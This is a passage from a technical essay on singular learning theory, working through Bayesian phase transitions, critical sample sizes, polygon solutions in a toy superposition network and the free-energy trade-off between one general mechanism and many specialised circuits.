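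Leaving out a channel of strength $s$ raises the mean squared error by $s^2$, which costs $s^2/2$ nats per sample under Gaussian noise. For $M$ inputs and $N$ outputs, Watanabe gives the complexity of a rank-$k$ model that cannot represent the truth as

$$\lambda = \frac{k(M+N-k)}{2}.$$

Drton and Plummer give the same value when the true rank is exactly $k$. The subtracted $k$ accounts for the freedom to mix the hidden units. For $M = N = 10$, a rank-1 map has 19 free dimensions: nine for the input direction, nine for the output direction and one for the strength. Its $\lambda$ is half that, 9.5. The rank-0 model, which always predicts zero, has $\lambda = 0$.

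If the strongest channel has $s = 0.5$, then learning it saves 0.125 nats per sample. This gives $R = 9.5/0.125 = 76$, and the rank-1 model overtakes the rank-0 model near $n = 467$. If two further channels have strengths 0.3 and 0.1, the whole sequence is:

| Change in rank | Δλ | ΔL | R | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 9.5 | 0.125 | 76 | 467 |
| 1 to 2 | 8.5 | 0.045 | 189 | 1,363 |
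| 2 to 3 | 7.5 | 0.005 | 1,500 | 14,358 |

A channel one fifth as strong needs about 30 times as much data, because the saving depends on the square of the strength. All four ranks are corners of the hull. The posterior could skip rank 1 only if the second channel were nearly as strong as the first, with $s$ above 0.473. Even then, rank 1 would trail by at most about 3 nats when the others overtook it, and a modest difference in the constants could restore it to the sequence.

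The free energy is a running total of prediction losses, so the switch to rank 1 comes later than the point where the rank-1 model starts to predict better. The average prediction loss is about $L + \lambda/n$, which becomes lower for the rank-1 model than for the rank-0 model at $n = R = 76$. By then the rank-1 model's total loss is nearly 32 nats higher, and its better predictions don't make up that difference until $n = 467$.

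These figures compare four separate models, each with its own rank limit and equal prior probability, rather than four phases of one large linear network. In a network that can represent higher ranks, the settings that compute the best rank-1 map form a saddle, where switching on a little of the next channel reduces the loss. Levine notes that the local $\lambda$ is undefined at such a point, because the volume of nearby settings that fit almost as well or better does not shrink to zero, and lists finding a replacement as an open problem. One candidate counts only the nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below.

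In Watanabe's experiment with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3, the rank-3 model had the lowest estimated free energy on all 100 datasets. On average, the rank-2 model's estimate was about 3,018 nats higher, and the rank-4 model's was only 6.8 nats higher. The rank-2 model did so much worse because it lacks a channel, which adds to its free energy with every sample, while the rank-4 model can represent the truth and is penalized only for unnecessary complexity.

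### How sharp the change is

Near the crossing, each extra sample changes the log-odds in favour of B by about $\Delta L - \Delta\lambda/n$. With equal constants, this equals

$$\Delta L\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log n_{cr}}\right)$$

at the crossing itself. In the rank example it is 0.105 nats per sample. Moving from odds of 10 to 1 against rank 1 to odds of 10 to 1 in favour takes 4.6 nats, and so about 44 samples, from $n = 445$ to $n = 489$.

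Murfet's example has a similar critical size but a much slower change. The odds are 10 to 1 against the more accurate solution at 358 samples and reach 10 to 1 in its favour only at 912. As a fraction of $n_{cr}$, the width of this interval is roughly $4.6/(\Delta\lambda(\log n_{cr}-1))$, so the sharpness depends mainly on the complexity gap $\Delta\lambda$. If two solutions differ by 1,000 in $\lambda$ and cross at 100,000 samples, the interval is about 44 samples wide, or 0.04% of the critical size. If they differ by only 1, the change is too gradual to call a jump.

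### What the constants do

An extra constant cost of $\Delta c$ nats for B delays the crossing by approximately $\Delta c$ divided by the change in log-odds per sample. In the rank example, each nat adds about 10 samples. The exact solution with a constant gap is

$$n_{cr} = -R\,W_{-1}\left(-\frac{e^{-\Delta c/\Delta\lambda}}{R}\right).$$

In a regular model, the curvature of the loss and the prior density at the solution determine the non-random part of the constant. Levine's derivation approximates the peak of the posterior by a bell curve, which gives

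$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \log\varphi(w^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at $w^*$. A valley that is ten times narrower in one direction has 100 times the curvature there and costs an extra 2.3 nats, as much as a prior that is ten times as wide.

Widening the prior tenfold in each of the 19 directions that the data determine in the rank-1 model adds 44 nats and raises the critical sample size from 467 to about 864. The data and both learning coefficients stay the same.

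Chen and colleagues include the prior when they predict transitions in a small network whose solutions look like polygons. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, so a solution with larger weights has a lower prior density and a higher constant. For one pair of solutions, including the prior raises the predicted critical sample size from 327 to 380. They assume that the prior accounts for most of $\Delta c$ and leave out the curvature.

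A constant can also create a crossing that the sign table rules out. Suppose B fits better by 0.01 nats and its $\lambda$ is lower by 1, but its constant is 12 nats higher. A then leads until about 566 samples, even though it is worse on both quantities that matter for large samples. We can be sure that B leads throughout only when its constant is no higher than A's.

If the two solutions have different multiplicities, there is also a $\log\log n$ term, which changes so slowly that Chen and colleagues treat it as part of the constant. Between a thousand and a million samples, $\log\log n$ rises only from 1.9 to 2.6.

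The constant is hard to calculate for singular models. Drton and Plummer knew of no singular case important to statistics in which anyone had succeeded. Without it, $R$ gives only the scale of the critical sample size. The estimate is most reliable when $\Delta\lambda\log n$ is much larger than any plausible difference between the two solutions' constants.

Some evidence suggests that the logarithmic term is accurate even in quite small samples. Drton and Plummer simulated a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and an unknown mixing weight, using 200 datasets at each of several sizes from 50 to 100. When the data came from two clusters, the complexity penalty grew as $1.49\log n$, compared with a predicted $1.5\log n$. When they came from a single normal distribution, it grew as $0.81\log n$, compared with a predicted $0.75\log n$. This model has only three parameters, though,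 and Chen and colleagues stress that for a larger model, the sample size at which the formula becomes accurate has to be determined empirically.

### Sampling noise

$\Delta L$ is a difference in population loss, but the posterior depends on the empirical losses. On a real sample, B's total loss is lower by $n\,\Delta L$ nats plus a random error with standard deviation $\sqrt{nv}$, where $v$ is the variance across observations of the difference between the two solutions' losses. Since $\sqrt{n}$ grows faster than $\log n$, this error could exceed the complexity term.

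It need not do so if $v$ shrinks along with the loss gap. Suppose $v$ is at most $C\,\Delta L$ for some constant $C$. With equal constants, $n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\log n$ at the crossing, so the noise there is at most

$$\sqrt{C\,n\,\Delta L} = \sqrt{C\,\Delta\lambda\log n}.$$

This is smaller than the complexity cost $\Delta\lambda\log n$ whenever that cost exceeds $C$. The assumption is reasonable when B is close to the truth and A is B with something missing. For a regression with unit Gaussian noise in which B is exactly right, $\Delta L$ is half the mean squared difference between the two predictions, and $v$ is about twice $\Delta L$ when that difference is small.

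In the rank example, $v$ is 0.28, so at 467 samples the noise has a standard deviation of 11.5 nats, compared with a complexity penalty of 58 nats. The transition is still visible, but the noise shifts it by roughly 110 samples in either direction from one dataset to another, much more than the 44 samples over which the odds reverse within a typical dataset. An average over many datasets will therefore show a more gradual change than any one of them.

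Noise within a phase matters less because it affects only the bounded remainder. Watanabe's rank experiment shows both kinds of noise. Across the 100 datasets, the gap between ranks 2 and 3 had a standard deviation of 227 nats, because the two models make different predictions. The gap between ranks 3 and 4, which can both represent the true map, had a standard deviation of 1.8 nats.

The argument fails when two solutions are wrong in different ways, because $v$ can then stay large even as $\Delta L$ approaches zero. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) analyses the limiting case, where the losses are equal but the predictions differ. In its example, the true curve rises, stays flat and then falls, but the model can only draw a single S-shaped step. One of the two best settings follows the rise and misses the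 fall, and the other does the opposite. Which one fits better depends on the sample. Because the posterior can favour the better fit, the expected free energy has an extra term, $-\mu\sqrt{n}$, with $\mu$ positive.

With unit noise, $v$ is about 0.19 in this example, so at 10,000 samples the gap between the two total losses is typically about 40 nats. A difference of 1 in $\lambda$ would contribute only 9 nats. If a slight asymmetry in the data made one of the steps better by 0.001 nats per sample, and that step also had a $\lambda$ higher by 1, the formula would put the crossing at 9,118 samples. Which step leads at that point would still depend largely on chance, because the accumulated saving equals one standard deviation of the noise only when $n$ reaches $v/\Delta L^2$, or about 190,000 samples.

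## Transitions predicted and sampled in small networks

To test the crossing formula, we need a network that is small enough for us to sample its posterior and whose competing solutions we can list, each with a known loss and λ. Chen and colleagues use the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions.

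### A network whose solutions are polygons

The network takes in six numbers, called features, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct the original six. It has a weight matrix $W$ with two rows and six columns, and a list $b$ of six biases. Its output is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. Every input has exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ has strength $x$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x\,W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)$. When two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, $W_i\cdot W_j$ is positive and each feature leaks into the other's output. At 90 degrees or more, $W_i\cdot W_j$ is zero or negative, so neither feature can raise the other's output.

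Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, therefore reconstruct four features perfectly, but a fifth arrow would cause leakage. The other two features are lost. Each lost feature gives an average squared error of 1/3 when it is active, so this square arrangement has a loss of 1/9, or 0.111.

A pentagon represents five features with arrows, and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. Negative biases suppress most of the leakage between features. When one feature is at full strength, its own output is 1.09 and its two neighbours' outputs are 0.14 instead of 0. The biases also erase any signal weaker than about 0.21. The loss is 0.06874, of which 0.0556 comes from the sixth feature, which the pentagon doesn't represent.

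A hexagon represents all six features, but less accurately. Its arrows are only 60 degrees apart, so it needs stronger negative biases. A feature at full strength produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbour's. Signals weaker than about 0.35 disappear. Even so, the loss falls to 0.04819.

Chen and colleagues prove that these regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They list 18 families of critical points for six features, including squares with unusual biases, but do not claim the list is complete. One variant of the pentagon, written 5⁺, gives the lost feature a bias of 1/12. This is the feature's average value, since it is active one time in six with an average strength of one half. Always outputting the average instead of zero lowers the loss by $(1/12)^2$, or 0.00694, to 0.06180.

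### Counting free directions

The network's 18 parameters are twelve coordinates for the arrows and six biases. For these polygons, the loss near the solution is a sum of squares in the directions that change the loss, so λ is half the number of those directions.

Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so every polygon has at least one free direction. The hexagon's other 17 directions all raise the loss, so its λ is 17/2 = 8.5.

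The pentagon has three more free directions because it does not use its sixth arrow. That arrow can move in two dimensions as long as it stays short, and its bias can take any sufficiently negative value. This leaves 14 directions that change the loss, so λ is 7. The 5⁺-gon lacks these three free directions because its sixth bias must equal 1/12 and its sixth arrow must have length zero. With a positive bias, any other length would change the output.

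| Solution | Free directions | λ | Loss | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| Hexagon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

The prior is a standard Gaussian on every parameter, so the prior term is half the squared length of the parameter vector, plus a constant shared by all solutions. This term is highest for the hexagon, which has longer arrows and larger biases.

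### The predicted transition

Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. The ratio $R$ is therefore 73, and if the constant terms are equal, the two free energies cross at 445 samples. The prior adds 2.7535 nats to the hexagon's free energy, which moves the crossing to 601 samples.

The complexity gap is small, so the change should be gradual. With the prior included, the odds shift from 10 to 1 for the pentagon at 471 samples to 10 to 1 for the hexagon at 727.

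The 5⁺-gon fits better than the pentagon, but the formula never predicts that it has the lowest free energy. It overtakes the pentagon only at about 1,600 samples, because its loss is just 0.00694 lower per sample while its λ is 1.5 higher. The hexagon has the same λ as the 5⁺-gon and a lower loss, so only its prior term can make its free energy higher, and its lower loss outweighs that term by about 200 samples. When the 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon, the hexagon's free energy is about 19 nats below both. The 5⁺-gon lies above the lower convex hull, and its prior term is nowhere near small enough to compensate.

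### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior at a range of sample sizes. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which treats the current parameters as a moving particle and uses the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves. For each sample size they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 draws per dataset.

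They classified each draw by finding the smallest convex shape around its six arrows, then counting the shape's corners and the draw's positive biases. A draw with five corners and no positive biases counts as a pentagon, even if its sixth arrow has some length. To check the labels, they arranged the draws on a two-dimensional map, ignoring rotations and the order of the arrows, and inspected examples from each cluster.

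The pentagon held the largest share of the posterior below 600 samples, and the hexagon held the largest share above 700. Small clusters of 5⁺-gons also appeared but never dominated.

The classification is reliable only in a middle range of sample sizes. Below about 400 samples, the posterior is so spread out that many draws lie near the border between two classes or resemble no known solution. High-loss variants of the square also start to make up an appreciable share of the draws. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the results below 400, even where they resemble the predicted curves.

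At very large sample sizes, the sampler fails instead. At 4,000 samples, most chains started in the 5⁺ phase and rarely left it, so the measured shares mainly reflected where the chains started. The diagnostics showed no such problem for runs around the transition, where chains visited both the leading phase and the minor ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with fewer features. With four, the square has zero loss, and the theory predicts that the posterior favors it at every sample size, which the sampling confirmed. With five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon, as predicted. The five-feature case is a weaker test of the critical sample size because the loss near a square follows different formulas in different directions. The paper lists values from 4 to 5.5 for the square's λ, and with the prior term included, these put the crossing anywhere from about 190 to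 380 samples.

### How much the agreement proves

The match between 601 and the observed range depends on the units of the loss. Chen and colleagues define the model by

$$p(x|w) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - f(x)\rVert^2\right),$$

so the loss in nats is half the squared error. However, the losses in their calculation, 0.06874 and 0.04819, are full squared errors without the ½. Their appendix describes the sampler as using the likelihood with the ½.

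For that likelihood, the true saving is 0.01028 nats per sample. The same calculation gives a critical size of 1,317, or 1,010 without the prior term. At 650 samples it would put the pentagon ahead by 5.8 nats, or more than 300 to 1, but the sampled shares cross at about that size. Either the sampling code also left out the ½, contrary to the paper's description, or the constants missing from the prediction make up the difference, but it is unclear from the paper which.

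Halving the loss has the same effect on $e^{-nL}$ as halving $n$, so it should exactly double the critical size, from 601 to 1,202. The formula gives 1,317 because its constant omits the curvature of the loss, which also changes when the loss is rescaled.

Chen and colleagues publish the coordinates of both polygons and a closed formula for the loss, which allow a rough estimate of what is missing. In a Gaussian approximation around each polygon, the curvature term (including the ½) is 4.3 nats lower for the hexagon than for the pentagon, because the loss rises only gently in the extra directions that the hexagon fixes. The pentagon also requires its unused arrow to be short and the corresponding bias to be negative. Near 500 samples, only about 6% of the prior meets this requirement without a substantial rise in loss, which adds about 2.7 nats to the pentagon's free energy.

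Together, these terms turn the prior's 2.75 nats in favour of the pentagon into about 4.3 nats in favour of the hexagon. The crossing then comes at roughly 490 samples with the ½ and about 240 without it. These figures are crude, because an error of one nat moves the first by about 140 samples and the posterior is far from Gaussian at this size.

The estimate also ignores sampling noise, which favours the pentagon. In 600 samples each feature appears about 100 ± 9 times, and the posterior can favour a pentagon that omits whichever feature has the fewest or weakest examples. Even so, the likelihood with the ½ gives an estimate closer to the observed range of 600 to 700. If the sampler used that likelihood, the close match with 601 is partly luck, because the errors from omitting the ½ and the constants roughly cancel.

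The sampled transition doesn't depend on any of this. The posterior moved from the simpler polygon to the more accurate one at a few hundred samples, and it never favoured the 5⁺-gon. The experiment supports the order of the phases and the rough scale of the critical sample size, but it is weak evidence that the formula can predict that size to within 10%.

### Recognising a phase by its λ

Chen and colleagues could count corners because they already knew the solutions. Tokuda, Nagata and Okada used a method that does not need a list of solutions in *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning* (2015). They fitted curves made of bell-shaped bumps, one per network unit, each with its own height, width and centre. The true curve had two bumps close together, and each of their 100 artificial datasets had 101 points with very little noise.

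The researchers used the inverse temperature β to change the weight of the data in the posterior, instead of adding data points. They calculated the effective amount of data as the number of points times β, divided by the noise variance. With β = 1, an effective amount of 10,000 could mean 10,000 points with a noise variance of 1, or 100 points with a variance of 0.01.

At each β they measured how fast the average total loss changes with the temperature $1/\beta$, which they call the Bayesian specific heat. For large samples the specific heat approaches λ, so a flat stretch in its graph indicates a phase and an abrupt change indicates a transition. To keep the sampler from getting stuck, they ran copies of the network at many temperatures and let copies at neighbouring temperatures swap parameters.

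The network with two units went through three phases:

- **Very little data.** The posterior was spread widely and did not locate the bumps.
- **A moderate amount.** The network used its two units to draw a single bump. Many settings of two units give the same single bump, so this solution is degenerate.
- **More data.** The posterior concentrated on the two true bumps.

The second transition came when the effective amount of data reached about 10,000. Around the same point, the free energy of a separate two-unit model fell below that of a one-unit model. The one-unit model showed only the first transition, so Tokuda and colleagues attribute the first transition to the prior and the second to the larger model's degeneracy.

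This test used 101 points, so it provides little information about noise in small samples. It also kept the data fixed while changing β, so it doesn't directly measure what happens as new points arrive. A later paper, *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data* (2020), partly addresses the first limitation. It proves that, for large $n$ and with β falling in proportion to $1/\log n$, the specific heat no longer depends on the particular noise in the dataset. In that limit, the specific heat identifies a typical phase of the model rather than an accident of one sample.

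### Changing the true function

A phase transition can also occur with $n$ fixed, if the function to be learned changes. Liam Carroll studied this in a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, he describes finding both abrupt and continuous transitions in the posteriors of small ReLU networks.

In the first experiment, the network takes two inputs and adds the outputs of two ReLU units and a constant. The inputs are spread uniformly over a square. Each unit has an arrow that gives the direction in which its output rises, and the length of the arrow, once multiplied by the size of the unit's output weight, gives the slope. The true function has the same form, with two arrows of length 1:

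$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad (-\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

At θ = 0 the arrows point in opposite directions. As θ increases to 90 degrees they turn towards each other, until both point straight up. The two true units then compute the same thing, and a single unit with twice the slope can replace them.

This gives two competing phases. In the first, both units are active, each with an arrow of length about 1. In the second, one unit has an arrow of length about 2 and the other unit contributes nothing, so its parameters are largely free. The second phase is more degenerate, but it represents the true function exactly only at 90 degrees.

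Carroll sampled the posterior at a series of angles, with four runs of 20,000 draws at each angle, and counted the draws in each phase. The phase with the most draws changed at θ = 1.26 radians, or 72 degrees, when the true arrows were about 36 degrees apart. From that angle onwards, most draws had one active unit, although two active units fitted better below 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, where both phases fitted perfectly, the phase with two active units had almost no posterior mass.

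The crossing condition explains this, with the sample size $n$ now fixed and the angle varying. As the arrows approach each other, the second unit reduces the loss by less, while its complexity penalty stays roughly the same. The transition occurs where $n\,\Delta L(\theta)$ falls to the size of that penalty, so more data should move the transition closer to 90 degrees.

ReLU networks violate the analyticity condition, so λ is not strictly defined for them. Watanabe has proved an upper bound on their free energy that replaces λ with half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. A network with two units and a constant has nine parameters, and one with a single unit and a constant has five, so the coefficients of log n are 4.5 and 2.5. At a thousand data points, these terms differ by about 14 nats. Upper bounds on the two free energies do not determine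 the difference between them, but sampling favors the smaller network, as the parameter counts suggest.

At 90 degrees, a difference in the Gaussian prior's highest density can't explain the preference for the phase with one active unit. That density is equal in the two phases because the smallest weights that implement each have the same total squared length. Carroll also saw the preference with wider priors, but this check is inconclusive because the sampler became unstable and some chains settled at high losses.

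The second experiment compares two solutions that are equally accurate at the start. The true function adds three ReLU units with arrows 120 degrees apart, all of which are off in a central region. Reversing all three arrows gives units that are all on in that region, where their slopes cancel. With a different output constant, the reversed network computes the same function as the original. Carroll found that the posterior nevertheless favoured the original.

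The two versions may have the same λ, in which case the preference comes from the constant terms. Part of the difference comes from the output constant, which must be −1 in the reversed version and 0 in the original. Under a standard Gaussian prior, this makes the reversed version's log prior density half a nat lower. Carroll then lengthened one of the true arrows, so that the slopes no longer cancelled. The reversed version fitted worse as the arrow grew, and its share of the posterior fell gradually to nothing by the time the arrow was about twice its original length, without any change in which version was preferred.

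### When data grow with the number of parameters

In all these examples, the model stays the same size while the data grow or the true function changes. Statistical physicists have long studied a different limit, in which the number of samples $n$ and the number of parameters $N$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/N$. Abrupt Bayesian transitions also occur in this limit.

Buhot and Gordon, in *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning*, consider points in $N$ dimensions that follow the same bell curve in every direction except one. Along that direction, the points form two clusters, centred at $\rho$ and $-\rho$ with width $\sigma$. The learner knows all of this except the direction, which it has to find. The overlap $R$ between its guess and the true direction is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they match.

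The clusters are symmetric about zero, so the average position of the points gives no clue. The variance along the special direction is $\rho^2+\sigma^2$, compared with 1 in every other direction. If the overlap starts to rise continuously from zero, it does so at

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{\left(1-\rho^2-\sigma^2\right)^2}.$$

For example, this gives 4 samples per dimension when $\rho = \sigma = 0.5$. Below the transition, the learner can infer essentially nothing about the direction from the data, however large $N$ is.

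If the clusters are narrow enough, the overlap can instead jump at a smaller α. When $\rho^2+\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is the same in all directions, so only the two-cluster shape distinguishes the true direction. That shape is almost invisible along a guessed direction with a small overlap, so $\alpha_c$ is infinite and a jump is the only possible transition.

The jump comes from a tradeoff between fit and volume, as in the polygon network. In many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the true one. The share of directions with overlap near $R$ shrinks roughly as $(1-R^2)^{N/2}$, so for $N = 1{,}000$ an overlap of 0.5 reduces the log volume by about 144 nats. The gain in fit is also proportional to $N$, because the number of samples is $\alpha N$. As $\alpha$ grows, a distant region with high overlap can become more probable than the region around zero without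 the posterior passing through the values between them.

Just before the jump, the region with high overlap is already a local optimum, but the learner that samples from the posterior does not reach it. Buhot and Gordon calculate that minimising a cost function designed for that value of α can find such a solution earlier. They derive these results with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, and assume a symmetry that they show holds wherever the overlap increases with α.

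Watanabe's formula does not cover this regime because it keeps the model fixed while $n$ goes to infinity. Only then does the remainder stay bounded while $\log n$ grows. Suppose a model has $N$ unknown means, each with a Gaussian prior of variance $1/N$, and every sample measures all of them with unit noise. The narrowing of the posterior relative to the prior costs exactly

$$\frac{N}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right).$$

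For fixed $N$ and very large $n$, the penalty $\frac{N}{2}\log(1+n/N)$ approaches $\frac{N}{2}\log n - \frac{N}{2}\log N$. The first term is the usual $\lambda\log n$, and the second is a constant. If $n = \alpha N$ with $\alpha$ fixed, the penalty is $\frac{N}{2}\log(1+\alpha)$, which has no $\log n$ term. With 1,000 means and 2,000 samples, $\lambda\log n$ is about 3,800 nats, while the true penalty is about 549. The difference of about 3,250 nats arises mainly because $\lambda\log n$ omits the constant, so comparing two solutions by $L$ and $\lambda$ alone could favor the wrong one.

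## One general mechanism against many specialised circuits

In the polygon network, going from the pentagon to the hexagon added one arrow and one bias, which raised λ by 1.5 and let the network represent one more feature. A network that handles many types of case can keep adding a separate circuit for each type, or it can use one mechanism that covers them all. To compare the two options, we need the λ of a collection of circuits.

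### When learning coefficients add

Suppose the excess loss is a sum, $K = K_1(u) + K_2(v)$, in which the first circuit's weights $u$ affect only $K_1$ and the second circuit's weights $v$ affect only $K_2$. Suppose also that the prior treats $u$ and $v$ as independent. The integral then splits into a product:

$$\iint e^{-n(K_1+K_2)}\varphi_1\varphi_2\,du\,dv = \left(\int e^{-nK_1}\varphi_1\,du\right)\left(\int e^{-nK_2}\varphi_2\,dv\right).$$

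Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the complexity costs add. From this, Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that

$$\lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2, \qquad m = m_1 + m_2 - 1.$$

For example, $a^2b^2 + c^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1$ and $m = 2 + 1 - 1 = 2$.

For the circuits' coefficients to add, the circuits must have separate weights and also contribute separately to the loss. If either circuit alone can get the answer right, the excess loss behaves like the product $K_1K_2$. Lin shows that λ is then the smaller of the two coefficients, so a redundant second circuit adds nothing to it.

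Circuits can also compensate for each other's errors. If two weights $a$ and $b$ feed the same output and only their sum matters, the excess loss is $(a+b)^2$ and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. The compensation has to be exact to change λ. If the excess loss is $a^2 + 1.8ab + b^2$, errors in $a$ and $b$ largely cancel when they have opposite signs, but λ is still 1. The interaction only lowers the constant term in the free energy by 0.8 nats.

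A real network also has weights that run between its circuits. For example, a layer with 20 inputs and 20 outputs might consist of two circuits with 10 inputs and 10 outputs each. Each circuit has 100 weights, and another 200 weights connect each circuit's inputs to the other's outputs. If the data determine every weight, each circuit has λ = 50, but the layer has λ = 200 rather than 100, because the data also constrain the 200 connecting weights to zero. Adding the circuits' λ values is correct only if the connecting weights are absent or free to vary, for instance because each circuit's inputs are zero whenever the other's outputs matter.

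### Shared parts and interactions

Two circuits can have a lower total λ if they share parts. Suppose a module has 100 weights and each circuit needs 60 of them at particular values. If each circuit has its own copy of the module, together they constrain 120 weights, which gives λ = 60 if the loss is quadratic in each weight. If they share one copy and need the same values for the weights they both use, they constrain between 60 and 100 weights, depending on the overlap, so λ is between 30 and 50.

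More generally, if $K$ circuits share a part that contributes $\lambda_s$ and each adds a further $\lambda_h$, the total is $\lambda_s + K\lambda_h$. At the extreme, the mechanism is fully general and a new type of case adds nothing.

However, interactions between circuits can also raise λ. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a network made of two modules. When the modules are separate, the parameters of each can change along its own free directions without affecting the other. But if the first module passes values to the second, some changes that were harmless within the first now disturb the second, so fewer directions remain free, and each extra value passed adds a constraint.

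The cross-shaped loss $a^2b^2$ is again a simple illustration. Two independent free directions would give λ = 0, but their interaction raises λ to 1/2.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from this that networks with weakly interacting modules should tend to have lower λ. They call the argument heuristic and say it holds only if all else is equal. Sharing a part removes duplicate weights but creates interactions, and we can't tell which effect is larger in a particular network without calculating or measuring its λ.

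### When a circuit pays for itself

Let type $k$ make up a fraction $p_k$ of the data, and suppose a circuit with coefficient $\lambda_k$ lowers the loss on each case of that type by $\delta_k$ nats. If the costs add, including this circuit changes the free energy by $-n p_k\delta_k + \lambda_k\log n$, apart from constants. The circuit therefore pays for itself when

$$n\,p_k\,\delta_k > \lambda_k\log n.$$

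This is the earlier crossing condition with $R = \lambda_k/(p_k\delta_k)$. It does not depend on the other circuits, so the posterior adds circuits one at a time, starting with those that save the most loss per unit of λ.

Now add a general mechanism with coefficient $\lambda_g$, which handles every type but leaves an error of $\varepsilon_k$ nats on cases of type $k$. Let $S$ be the set of types that have their own circuits. The general mechanism has a lower free energy than this collection when

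$$n\left(\sum_{k\notin S}p_k\delta_k - \sum_k p_k\varepsilon_k\right) > \left(\lambda_g - \sum_{k\in S}\lambda_k\right)\log n.$$

The left bracket is the loss on the cases the collection misses, minus the general mechanism's remaining error. The right bracket is the general mechanism's extra complexity. To have the lowest free energy, the general mechanism has to beat the best collection available at that sample size, which may be a single low-complexity shortcut.

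### A thousand types of case

In this invented example, there are 1,000 types of case. Handling a case correctly saves 1 nat, roughly what a network gains by raising the probability of the right answer from 37% to 100%. Each specialised circuit has λ = 5. The general mechanism has λ = 200 and leaves no error. For now, all the constants are equal.

If the types are equally common, the general mechanism reduces the loss by 1 nat on every sample, so $R$ is 200 and the mechanism lowers the free energy from about 1,460 samples. A single circuit reduces the loss by 1 nat on only one sample in a thousand, so its $R$ is 5,000 and it would lower the free energy only from about 54,500 samples. The general mechanism adds 40 times as large a complexity penalty as a circuit, but it reduces the loss 1,000 times as fast. By the time a circuit could lower the free energy on its own, the general mechanism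 already handles its cases, so adding the circuit would not reduce the loss.

Now suppose one type makes up 90% of the data and the other 999 share the remaining 10% equally:

| | Equal frequencies | One type at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit for the common type pays | no common type | about 15 |
| General mechanism takes the lead | 1,460 | 19,200 |
| Circuit for a rare type would pay | 54,500 | 670,000 |

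The common type's circuit improves the fit enough to outweigh its added λ almost at once. After that, the general mechanism can save only the 0.1 nats per sample that this shortcut misses, and its λ is 195 higher, so $R$ rises to 1,950. Without the shortcut, the general mechanism would still have taken the lead at 1,460 samples. With it, the general mechanism needs 13 times as many, although the number of types is the same.

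The delay depends mainly on how often the shortcut fails:

| Share of cases the shortcut misses | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mechanism takes the lead | 3,140 | 19,200 | 242,000 | 2.9 million |

The fixed cost matters about as much. Doubling $\lambda_g$ to 400 moves the crossing in the 10% column from 19,200 to about 42,000.

In real data, the frequencies of different types often fall off gradually, with no single dominant type. If the second type is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on down to the thousandth, the first circuit starts to lower the free energy at about 200 samples and the second at about 460. The general mechanism becomes the preferred solution near 1,900 samples, when six circuits are in place.

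### Small samples and rare types

We shouldn't take the figure of 15 samples literally, because the constants matter a lot at such a small sample size. An extra constant penalty of 10 nats would double it to 30.

Rare types raise the same problem even in large datasets. A circuit for type $k$ affects the loss only on cases of that type, so its weights have to be accurate to a tolerance of about $1/(np_k)$ instead of $1/n$. Its complexity cost is therefore

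$$\lambda_k\log(np_k) = \lambda_k\log n - \lambda_k\log(1/p_k),$$

plus the usual constants. The last term does not grow with $n$, so the formula treats it as part of the constant, but it can be large. For a type that makes up a thousandth of the data and a circuit with λ = 5, it lowers the cost by 35 nats.

If we include this term and set the other constants to zero, adding a circuit lowers the free energy once the sample contains about 13 cases of its type. With equal frequencies, this happens at a sample size of 12,700 instead of 54,500. In the example with one dominant type, it happens for the rare types at 127,000 instead of 670,000. The general mechanism still comes first in both, at almost the same sample size as before. In the example with gradually falling frequencies, about two dozen circuits are in place when the general mechanism takes over, instead of six, but the sample size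 at which it takes over only rises from 1,900 to 2,300. Thirteen cases is too few for us to trust the formula for a circuit with ten or more weights, so the figures for circuits are much less certain than those for the general mechanism.

λ itself can depend on the tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a single weight with excess loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. At coarse tolerances the fourth power dominates and λ is effectively 1/4. At fine tolerances the square dominates and λ is 1/2. With $c = 0.1$, the change comes at a tolerance of about 0.0001, or roughly 10,000 samples. They therefore suggest measuring λ at a chosen loss scale when studying real networks, instead of taking the limit of infinite data.

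### Whether the general mechanism leaves an error

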